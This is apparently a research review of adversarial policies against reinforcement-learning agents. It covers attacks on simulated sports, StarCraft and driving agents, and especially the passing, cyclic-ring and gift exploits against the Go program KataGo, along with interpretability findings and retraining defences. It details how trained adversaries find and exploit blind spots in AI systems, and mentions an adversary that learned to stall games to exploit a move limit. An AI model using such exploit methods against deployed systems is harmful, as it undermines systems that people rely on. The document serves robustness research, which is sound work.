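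A second stage focuses on *critical states*, the moments when a mistake by the victim does it the most harm. Another learned policy finds these moments by replacing some of the victim's actions with random ones and seeing which replacements do the most damage. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed in 52% of games with none of its actions replaced, 57% with random actions at arbitrary moments, and 79% with the same number of random actions at critical moments. The adversary then earns extra reward for changes that barely alter what the victim observes but greatly alter what it does. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained adversaries to provoke large deviations in a victim's actions.

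In You Shall Not Pass, the complete method won 85% of games, against 51% for Gleave and colleagues' attack in the same tests. Most of the gain came from the rewards from GPT-4o, since the method won 80% with them and without the second stage. In three simulated driving tasks, such as merging onto a motorway, the complete method succeeded 54% to 60% of the time, compared with 27% to 33% for the older attack.

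The method no longer needs a hand-written objective, but it adds the assumption that the attacker can see the victim's observations as well as its own. Its sumo reward also gives points for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, all of which a good wrestler would do anyway. Jiang and colleagues' main experiments include no masking test and no games against other opponents, so they can't show whether the attacker is exploiting the victim or just wrestling better.

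### Predicting the victim

The Go adversary predicts its victim's moves by running the victim's network. An attacker with only black-box access can't do this, but it can train another network to imitate the victim's observed behaviour. Bui and colleagues train this imitator alongside the adversary. A second network learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the victim's, while the imitator learns to fool it. At every timestep, the adversary receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. In a variant, the imitator also learns to reduce the adversary's reward, which gives the adversary a slightly tougher model of the victim to plan around.

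In Sumo Humans, the adversary with the basic imitator won 73% of its games, compared with 36% for Guo and colleagues' attack, 22% for Gleave and colleagues' attack, and 7% for an ordinary opponent. If draws count as successes, the three attacks' rates are closer, at 88%, 77% and 61%, so much of the improvement came from turning draws into wins. The imitator did not help in You Shall Not Pass.

Three teams have tested earlier attacks on You Shall Not Pass alongside their own, which allows a rough check on the numbers. The table gives the percentage of games each type of blocker won.

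| Blocker | Tests by Guo and colleagues | Tests by Bui and colleagues | Tests by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 38 | – |
| Gleave and colleagues' attack | 52 | 56 | 51 |
| Guo and colleagues' attack | 74 | 68 | 74 |
| Bui and colleagues' attack | – | 67 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues' attack | – | – | 85 |

All three teams found that Gleave and colleagues' attack beats the runner slightly more than half the time, far below the original 86%. The most likely reason is that 86% was the best of five training runs, while Guo and colleagues, for example, plotted averages. The attack still does better than an ordinary blocker. The newest method's 85% is no higher than the best run from 2019, so the later algorithms may have made success more reliable without improving the best result by much.

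All of these attacks assume a frozen victim. Bui and colleagues illustrate the risk with rock-paper-scissors. An adversary trained against a victim that always plays rock learns to play paper, and then loses every round if the victim switches to scissors. They also proved a limit on how much a small change in the victim can matter. If the victim's policy moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the most that an adversary can earn against it changes by no more than

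$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;\max_s|\Delta r(s)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The distance $\varepsilon$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. $\Delta r(s)$ is the adversary's reward minus the victim's in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of each timestep's reward relative to the one before. The limit is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Gleave and colleagues used, the fraction is about 11,700 times the largest single-step difference in reward, but no adversary's total can be more than 100 times that difference in either direction. The formula therefore rules nothing out unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003, meaning the victim has barely changed, so it gives an attacker little assurance against a victim that keeps learning.

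### Attackers outside the contest

In all the attacks described so far, the adversary is the victim's opponent or shares a road with it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents, which belong to neither side and take no part in the victim's task. They can affect the victim only by being in the same place.

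A bystander doesn't know the victim's rewards and may see only part of the scene. The researchers therefore build its reward from ways in which the victim might fail, such as taking damage or running out of time. A network with a memory of earlier timesteps estimates how much each moment contributed. It trains by minimising

$$\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{l} M(o_t)\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is a single score based on whether the victim failed, $M(o_t)$ is the network's estimate from what the neutral agents can see at time $t$, and $l$ is the length of the game. The attacker needs to know only how each game ended.

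They tested the attack on small StarCraft II battles in which learned agents fight the game's built-in computer player. On four maps, the victims' win rates fell from 95–100% to 0–10%. On one of these maps, where two teams of eight marines fight, the win rate fell from 95% to 8%.

Neutral units might lower the victims' win rate just by getting in the way. Peng and colleagues did not report results for neutral agents that stood still or moved at random, but they trained some with an older type of reward. On the eight-marine map, those agents lowered the win rate by about 20%, compared with 80% for the new method, so obstruction alone can't explain the result there. On the hardest map, both methods lowered it by about 90%. Peng and colleagues conclude that agents with difficult tasks are more vulnerable. It may also be that the victims on that map were winning so narrowly that almost any disturbance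 would have made them lose.

The method was less effective in a driving simulator. On a motorway, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with three attacking cars around a single victim, it fell from 72% to 28%. These results don't match the researchers' summary, which gives the win rate under attack as 10% or lower in every scenario.

Driving results are also hard to interpret as evidence of a flaw in the victim. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity like driving. Three cars acting together could probably make a faultless driver crash or stop. To show a specific weakness, a driving experiment would need to compare the victim with a more careful driver facing the same attackers.

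### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is *adversarial training*, in which the victim trains on attacks until it learns to counter them. Gleave and colleagues tried it in You Shall Not Pass by *fine-tuning* the runner, or continuing its training. One version played only against the adversary, and another against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random before each game.

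Both versions reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%. The version trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. The version with mixed training kept most of that skill, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from just under half to 57%.

The researchers then froze the fine-tuned runners and trained new adversaries against them. This is an *adaptive attack*, an attack optimised afresh against the defended system. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original adversary had made it fall without touching it.

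Gleave and colleagues find this encouraging, because the defence seems to have stopped the runner from being confused by what it sees and forced the attacker to interfere physically. But the runner was still no safer against a determined attacker than before. They suggest repeating the process with a growing pool of opponents and training for a long time against each. Their experiment covered one round in one game, so it can't show whether attackers would eventually run out of new attacks.

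Guo and colleagues found that retraining against a stronger adversary gave a victim better protection. After retraining against an adversary of the older type, their StarCraft victim won or drew 87% of its games against that adversary but only 4% against their own stronger one. A victim retrained against the stronger adversary won or drew 89% of its games against it and 99% against the weaker one. The retraining also included ordinary games, and the victims' results against ordinary opponents stayed the same or improved. These comparisons used existing adversaries, so they don't show how the retrained victims would fare against an adaptive attack.

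Retraining caused a much larger drop in normal performance in Peng and colleagues' experiments. On one map, it raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. Results like these have led researchers, including Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *PATROL*, to design training methods specifically for the problem.

### How capable the victims were

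Gleave and colleagues point out that their victims could beat a range of opponents, so they were not just tuned to one training partner. This is still a modest standard. Simulated sumo has no ranking of human players to measure an agent against, some of the kickers struggled against a limp goalkeeper, and Guo and colleagues' StarCraft victim lost more than half its games to an ordinary opponent. The masking test shows why these particular victims lose, but not whether a highly capable agent would have the same flaw, since better training might have removed it.

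One theoretical reason to expect that better training would not be enough is that self-play can settle at a *local* equilibrium, where neither player can gain from a small change to its policy but one of them could gain from a large one. An adversary starts from random behaviour, so it can end up with a policy far from any the victim has met. Gleave and colleagues therefore expect their attack to work against such policies, and the argument applies to strong victims too. However, it leaves open how often a stronger victim would lose and how much training the adversary would need. Measuring these requires a victim with a record against strong human players, which the best Go programs have.

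## Experiments attacking the Go program KataGo

KataGo suits these experiments because people know how strong it is and its developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so an attacker can practise on weak versions first. Wang and colleagues first found a trick that makes KataGo pass too early. After patching KataGo against the trick, they attacked again and found the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a ring of KataGo's stones.

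### The rules that matter

The *liberties* of a connected group of stones are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can normally play there only if the move captures the group, so a group with two separate eyes is permanently safe. A group is *dead* if its owner can no longer save it, even if it is still on the board.

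A ring of stones has liberties on its outer side and may have more on its inner side. If the ring encloses a small enemy group, either group may be in danger, depending on whether one has two eyes and, if neither does, which runs out of liberties first. If the small group survives while other enemy stones close in from outside, the ring dies.

Under the computer rules used in these experiments, the game ends after two passes. Each player then scores one point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point in regions that touch only their stones. White gets another 6.5 points for moving second. A stray enemy stone in a region prevents a player from scoring the region's empty points, unless the region lies inside a *pass-alive* group, which the opponent could not capture even if its owner passed on every turn. Enemy stones in such regions are removed before the count.

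### How the adversary learns

The adversary's network is of the same type as KataGo's but much smaller, and takes about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. It starts with random weights because copying KataGo's would break the gray-box assumption, and because a random start encourages the adversary to explore odd ways of playing instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. But a random network loses almost every game, so wins and losses alone teach it very little. The adversary can still learn from lost games because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end.

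Before each move, the adversary runs a modified version of KataGo's tree search that draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy head. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it rejects any trap that a good player would avoid.

Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo answers it. Ordinary search would value the move as a loss. If KataGo's policy head assigns 95% probability to moves that ignore the trap, the adversary's search values the trap move at close to a 95% chance of winning.

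At its own turns, the adversary chooses which branch to explore with the same formula as KataGo, but it averages the value estimates differently:

$$\bar V_\alpha(c) = \frac{\sum_{y} w(y)\,\hat V(y)}{\sum_{y} w(y)}.$$

The sum covers $c$ and every position the search has examined beyond it. For each position $y$ in the sum, $\hat V(y)$ is its estimated value, and the weight $w(y)$ is 1 if the adversary is to move or the game is over, and 0 if KataGo is to move. Victim-play trains the adversary only on its own turns, so its network has not been trained to evaluate positions where KataGo is to move.

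KataGo's policy head only describes how KataGo plays without search, so an adversary that relies on it underestimates an opponent that does search. Wang and colleagues also built a more faithful version, which runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so an adversary that uses 600 visits against KataGo at 4,096 would need roughly 2.5 million evaluations per move. The researchers therefore trained with the policy-head version and tried the full-search version only in smaller tests.

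The opponents got harder as training went on. For the cyclic attack, this curriculum began with one of KataGo's earliest networks, playing without search, and progressed through eleven networks up to the strongest one with a reliable rating. KataGo's search was then increased from 2 visits to 131,072, mostly by doubling. The adversary moved on to the next opponent when it won more than half its games, a threshold that rose to 75% once KataGo began to search.

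### The passing exploit

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, starting from a network about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo's strongest network. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network without search.

The adversarial program wins by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary's stray stones still cancel KataGo's territory. Wang and colleagues examined another 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After placing its last stone, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average. If it then passed, it stood to lose by an average of 86 points.

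KataGo's network was therefore wrong by about 220 points, which is consistent with it counting the scattered stones as already removed. A neural network can learn the correct answer, since the adversary's own network typically predicted the score to within about two points. The researchers conjecture that KataGo's network erred because the games were too different from its self-play.

Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that the exploit is a technicality by noting that KataGo was trained under the computer rules, but it was also trained under many other rule sets. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that games under these exact rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or 10% to 20% if games under rules with only minor relevant differences are included. No other rule set was more common, so KataGo should have been able to handle this one. Even so, the exploit is weak evidence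 about superhuman play, because it stops working once KataGo uses 32 visits.

A little search is enough because the mistake shows up only two moves ahead. If the search tries a pass for KataGo followed by a pass for the adversary, the game ends and the true score replaces the network's estimate. At 8 visits, the adversary's win rate dropped to 15%. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search in full still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16.

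Simpler opponents could sometimes exploit the same weakness. A program that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, usually because of White's 6.5 extra points. The network from a quarter of the way through training, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. None of these simple attacks worked well once KataGo used at least 4 visits.

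### The patch and what it led to

Wang and colleagues then wrote a passing rule into KataGo's code. The patched program may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory, and it may not play inside that territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 games against it, which confirms that KataGo had been losing because it passed too early. The patched version was slightly weaker in ordinary play, winning 46% of its games against the original, with or without search. The patch also makes KataGo keep playing after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents.

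The patch also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs called *seki*, where two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. In one seki, the original KataGo passed and went on to win by 8.5 points. The patched version had no other move, so it played into the standoff and lost by 25.5. The researchers found the weakness when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. This adversary steered games towards seki and consistently beat the patched version, but lost to the original.

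The cyclic attack emerged when the team repeated the original procedure, with random starting weights, against the patched program. It developed gradually. A Go expert on the team studied games from about ten stages of training and found no consistent strategy in the early stages, only captures that KataGo's weaker networks had failed to prevent.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary reliably got KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties. It surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could have captured but usually left alone. The adversary often captured the group after KataGo filled one of its last two liberties to connect two parts of it. The attack worked against KataGo's strongest network when it played without search, but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits.

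One of KataGo's earliest networks became harder to beat during this phase, but the expert doubts that it judged the positions any better. The network made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save the group. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used the ring. It still struggled against deep search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to build traps that took more moves to close.

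### A cyclic game

The game described earlier, which KataGo lost using 1,600 visits, is typical of the attack. The small group that KataGo surrounded was a square of four stones. Elsewhere the adversary played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The team suspects that this later helped the adversary, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it seemed safe to ignore moves there.

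The adversary later used the supposedly dead stones in its encirclement. After move 189 sealed the ring in, the game lasted another 109 moves, but neither KataGo nor a strong human in its place could have recovered.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, but it does not always fall smoothly. In one randomly chosen game, the estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, while the players fought by repeatedly retaking single stones. The adversary's estimate was less confident and changed much more slowly.

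The winning margins are large because the adversary either captures an enormous group or gives up most of the board and gets nothing in return. In ten sample games at 4,096 visits, published on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

The expert also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring, sometimes because it modeled KataGo as playing without search and wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with moves that a player tidying up a won game would also normally make. A win for KataGo therefore does not show that it had detected the danger.

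### Win rates

The table gives the final adversary's results against the strongest rated network. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Off | 50 | 82% |
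| 10,000,000 | Off | 50 | 72% |

The adversary had trained only against the patched program, but its attack also worked with the patch off. This shows that the attack, unlike the seki trick, did not depend on a side effect of the patch.

The last two rows are much less precise than the others. The adversary won 36 of 50 games at ten million visits, so its true win rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran that search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken it slightly for a given number of visits. The adversary still won most of the games while examining about one position for every 17,000 that KataGo examined.

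The adversary used 14% as much training compute as KataGo, and nearly half of this went to raising its win rate by the last few percentage points. A version that had used 4.7% already won 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. More search did not help the finished adversary, which did best with 128 to 600 visits. This suggests that its strength comes from a learned strategy and not from calculating further ahead.

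The attack also needs a large board. During training the adversary played on boards of every size from 7 by 7 upwards, but it built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### Reaching a losing position by legal play

Finding a position that KataGo misplays is easier than leading KataGo into one. Wang and colleagues built an extreme example by hand, in which Black has several disconnected columns of stones next to a large white group. Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them at once, and otherwise Black connects any two. Eventually the columns form a wall, and Black captures the white group. When KataGo plays this position against itself, Black loses 40% of the time. The researchers conjecture that KataGo struggles because the plan, though simple, has to go right on every move for a long time. A position like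 this would hardly ever arise in a real game.

Lan and colleagues' 2022 attack, which adds two stones to the board, likewise doesn't show whether an opponent could profit from KataGo's misjudgement. It shows only that KataGo's judgement can be fragile at fewer than 50 visits, because a deeper search rates the altered position about the same as the original. The cyclic adversary starts from an empty board and has to reach positions where KataGo loses through moves that KataGo is free to answer. Its win rate therefore measures both how badly KataGo misjudges rings and how reliably an opponent can get it to build them.

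### What deeper search fixes

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, because it would play out every line to the end. More search also helps at practical depths. The expert took ten games that KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. When KataGo searched these positions again, it preferred a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

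KataGo needs much more search to avoid losing a ring than to avoid the passing trick because it must look more moves ahead to find its mistake. If the value head rates nearly every continuation as a certain win, a move that saves the ring looks no better than the alternatives. The search explores that move more only after it has followed one of the alternatives to the capture, or close to it.

The adversary learned to make this harder. In 25 of the adversary's wins at the lower search setting, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins against KataGo at ten million visits. The number of possible continuations grows quickly with each extra move, so looking two moves further ahead can take much more search. The researchers also let KataGo search five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, using a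 billion visits for each, and it still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments.

The adversary's win rate falls from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million, but this decline probably overstates how much KataGo's judgement improves. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves using a version that doesn't search at all, so its predictions also get worse as KataGo searches more. At one million visits the adversary lost nine of its 50 games, and the expert found that it had given up a winning position in five of them. When the adversary simulated KataGo with some search, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of these positions, while one needed 100,000. If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

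### Signs inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the misjudgement inside KataGo's network. They took positions containing a ring and broke it by changing or moving one or two stones, in ways that left the score, the safety of every group and the best next move almost or entirely unchanged. A network that judged groups correctly should process the two versions in nearly the same way.

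The network has 41 main layers, each made up of *channels*, which are grids holding one number for each point of the board. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed sharply across the whole board when the ring was broken. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels stood out in all three pairs of positions with and without a ring, though the difference was fainter in the pair where the ring really was safe. In a fourth pair, where the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone, the channels showed nothing unusual.

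The same channels of layer 26 also differed between the older network and one produced after KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. Across nine successive networks, those trained on rings differed from the rest mainly in the later layers, especially from about layer 21.

These results link the channels to rings but do not prove that the channels cause the error. The researchers note that the problem may begin before layer 26, since the networks already diverge by then. They report no experiment in which they altered the channels and measured the effect on the evaluation. The sample is also small, at four pairs of positions.

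### Why rings might be hard to judge

Wu set out the most detailed theory in the online discussion of the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, which means that each layer works out its numbers for a point from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a large group therefore has to travel stone by stone through many layers. Wu suggests that the network learned to count liberties by passing running totals along the group. One can write the total that stone $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$ as

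$$m_{s\to t} = \ell(s) + \sum_{u \neq t} m_{u\to s},$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the number of liberties next to $s$, and $u$ runs over the other stones of the group that touch $s$. (Wu's version also corrects for liberties that several stones share.)

This method works on a group with ends. In a straight line of 20 stones with one liberty each, the totals stop growing once they have travelled the length of the line, and every stone ends up with the correct count of 20. If the 20 stones form a ring, the totals keep growing because they never reach an end. After 40 steps, each stone has received 40 from each side, and its own liberty brings the count to 81. A group with 81 liberties would be almost impossible to capture, so a network that counted like this would treat it as safe and not defend it.

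The correct method has to track which stones have already been counted, which takes up more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn this harder method. Small rings around a single eye are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

Wu's best evidence is that KataGo stops misjudging the position when it is edited to break the ring but keep the group inside surrounded. This also answers an objection to his theory. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that the theory can't fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his theory, since it copes with such liberties until the group closes into a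 ring.

The error may not be limited to liberties. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, Wu describes a similar miscount of eyes. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he gives the example of a rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones by how many of the four points diagonal to the eye the opponent controls. The rule usually works but fails for a group that forms a loop, where two apparently false eyes can keep the group alive. People also get this wrong at first but usually learn it after a few examples.

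Wu said he was over 70% confident in the general idea but had no direct confirmation. The simple picture of neighbours passing totals leaves out components he had added to KataGo's network, which gather information from the whole board within a single layer and made the network much stronger. These components don't refute the theory, because a summary of the whole board need not reveal whether a particular chain of stones joins up with itself.

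Others attribute the mistake to self-play, in which a program trains by playing against a copy of itself and can keep a mistake that neither copy provokes. This explanation doesn't depend on the type of network, and a later test favours it over one based on convolution alone, because a program built on a vision transformer was also vulnerable. Self-play and Wu's theory are compatible, since self-play explains why KataGo had so little experience of endangered rings, and Wu's theory explains why it made this particular mistake without that experience. The evidence is stronger for the scarcity of examples than for the counting method, because KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions improved within two months of its developers adding such positions to the training.

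### Other Go programs

If the weakness comes from features that many programs share, the attack should also work on programs that the adversary was not trained against. Wang and colleagues tested it on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two programs trained by a similar method, without training the adversary further. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions a move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. Both were very probably superhuman at these settings, and each won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits.

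The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It won these games by capturing rings. These rates are low, but higher than a player that loses to amateurs would normally achieve. A member of the team calculated in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250.

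The test was also hard because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves, and its actual opponents kept replying differently. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, by hand on ring positions and found that they misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thinks the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had never trained against these programs. They may also prefer moves that make a ring harder to set up. A strong human player using the ring can adjust to such differences.

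The adversary's success also varied among KataGo's networks. The version that beat the strongest network without search also did well against one from a quarter of the way through training, but poorly against a much earlier one. The passing adversary became so specialised that its win rate against the first network it had trained against fell to about 22%. An exploit can therefore work against many opponents even if an adversary's way of carrying it out is tuned to one of them.

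Go programs had well-known weaknesses before the ring attack. Many misread *ladders*, long diagonal chases whose outcome depends on stones at the far side of the board, and some went wrong in an opening so complicated that a single unusual move decides it. Wu dealt with both in KataGo by hand, giving the network the output of a separate ladder-reading routine and adding many variations of the opening to its training. The ring attack was harder to anticipate. Programmers already knew that bots could misjudge ring-shaped groups, but Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained the adversary, and nobody had shown that an opponent could cause the mistake at will. The attack works against deep search and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, so a developer can't block it by having the program memorise one.

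## Experiments testing defences in Go

The ring attack looks easy to defend against, because a person who has seen it once can capture the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues tested whether Go programs could learn to do the same with extra training on ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, or a different type of neural network. Go ought to favour the defender, because the programs are far stronger than people and an opponent can make only legal moves. In principle, a program can also become harder to exploit without losing any ordinary strength.

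### Three measures of robustness

Exploitability can't show whether a defence has helped, because almost every Go program, defended or not, would score the maximum of 1. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness in three other ways.

A program is *human-robust* if it makes no losing blunders that a person would avoid. In this test, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if the person would consistently get a much better result. The observer chooses which moves to hand over so that the person doesn't have to predict the program's mistakes. The person must also make the better move on purpose. Beginners often rush to capture stones that are already dead, which might break up an attack by luck, but they lose the habit as they improve.

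*Training-compute robustness* is the amount of computation an attacker needs. For a victim with policy $\pi$, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(\pi_\alpha) : \Pr(\pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\,\},$$

where $C(\pi_\alpha)$ is the cost of training the adversary $\pi_\alpha$. The minimum covers adversaries that use no more computation per move than the victim. Every successful attack gives an upper limit on $R_p$, because a cheaper attack may exist. For $p = 0.5$, the victim's own training cost is always an upper limit, since a second program identical to the victim would win half its games.

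An attacker who has the victim's weights can win about half its games without any training by running a copy of the victim. A gray-box attacker could seemingly do the same by querying the victim's network for moves. A win rate near 50% is therefore unimpressive unless the adversary uses much less search than the victim or plays poorly against other opponents.

*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare each victim's results against an adversary with its results against a copy of itself that always uses 512 visits. The copy loses more often as the victim's visits increase. Against the strongest adversaries, which use 600 visits, the defended victims needed more search than they did against the copy. This comparison matters because several of the adversaries' win rates reported below are under 50%, which would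 not be evidence of a weakness in the victim if both sides searched equally.

### Why the attack must adapt

Attackers can study a defended program after its release for as long as their budget allows. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, trained against the defended version. Replaying an old adversary tests only one of the many policies an attacker could use, and usually one that the defended program has already trained against. For example, the passing patch completely stopped the passing adversary but did not protect against attacks that use rings of stones.

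Tseng and colleagues trained their adaptive attackers with the victim-play method from the original Go experiments. They usually started from an existing ring-building adversary and continued its training against the defended victim. To look for different attacks, they started some runs from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings.

### Training from seeded positions

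KataGo's developers made the first attempt to fix the weakness. In mid-December 2022, they changed the program's official training run so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with a ring attack already under way. David Wu chose the positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting versions in which the same group had a different number of liberties or eyes. KataGo learned from these games as usual. Wu later added rings that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

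The defence took effect gradually. Before the change, the original adversary won all 50 games against KataGo's newest 60-layer network at 200 visits. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues found that it won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against the latest 60-layer network playing without search, and none of 50 games at 32 visits.

The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the computation of its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in the published sample game the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The run ended because of a conference deadline, and the training curve suggested that the win rate could have gone higher. However, each percentage point took much more computation than it had against the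 undefended program. The adversary's win rate against the undefended 2022 network also fell from 97% to 56%.

KataGo continued to train on ring positions. By December 2023, its strongest network had received more than three times as much of this training as the May network. Tseng and colleagues attacked it by fine-tuning the previous adversary for 1,098 GPU-days, regularly switching to the latest KataGo network. The resulting adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

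This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had varied the shape more. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had reduced the number of rings that worked. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack by hand at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search for the danger.

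In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and fine-tuned it for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were larger and more oblong. Pelrine copied this attack and, on his third attempt, beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

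The new adversary also did better than its predecessor against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games. It had never trained against that network and had received about a quarter as much fine-tuning as its predecessor. This weakens the case that the December network was hard to exploit. The earlier adversary may have spent most of its training improving an unusually narrow version of the attack.

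A person would defend against all these rings in the same way. Training protected KataGo well against the kinds of ring included in that training, but KataGo did not learn a general rule that also covered new kinds.

### The gift exploit

One of the attacks on the December 2023 network does not use rings. The adversary, which had started from the early version, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a spot where the rule against repeating a board position stops KataGo from capturing one back. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

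Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even if it had been able to recapture.

The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024 visits. The attack requires KataGo to search the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows, and the loss always becomes detectable within a small, fixed number of moves. In a ring attack, KataGo's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so the danger can stay hidden for much longer. Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand against KataGo at one visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

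The gift adversary won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even at 4 visits. The weakness it exploited probably existed before the training on rings, unlike the one the passing patch created, because Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions the adversary produced. The adversary had probably specialised in leading the December network into those positions. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

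During training, the adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures, until 59% of them reached the limit of about 900 moves, at which point the position on the board decided the winner. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. Counting games that reached the limit as losses cut their share to 22%, and penalising them more than ordinary losses eliminated them. Without these changes, the adversary might have learned only to stall, and the researchers might have wrongly concluded that KataGo was safe.

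### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training from seeded positions requires someone to have already found the attack and chosen good examples. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by training a victim and an adversary in turn. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original ring-building adversary. In each round, they trained the victim on 82% self-play games and 18% games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary until it learned to win again or used up its compute budget.

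After nine rounds, the final victim could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. With 256 visits, each victim won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. The victims rarely won every game, even though these adversaries were very weak players.

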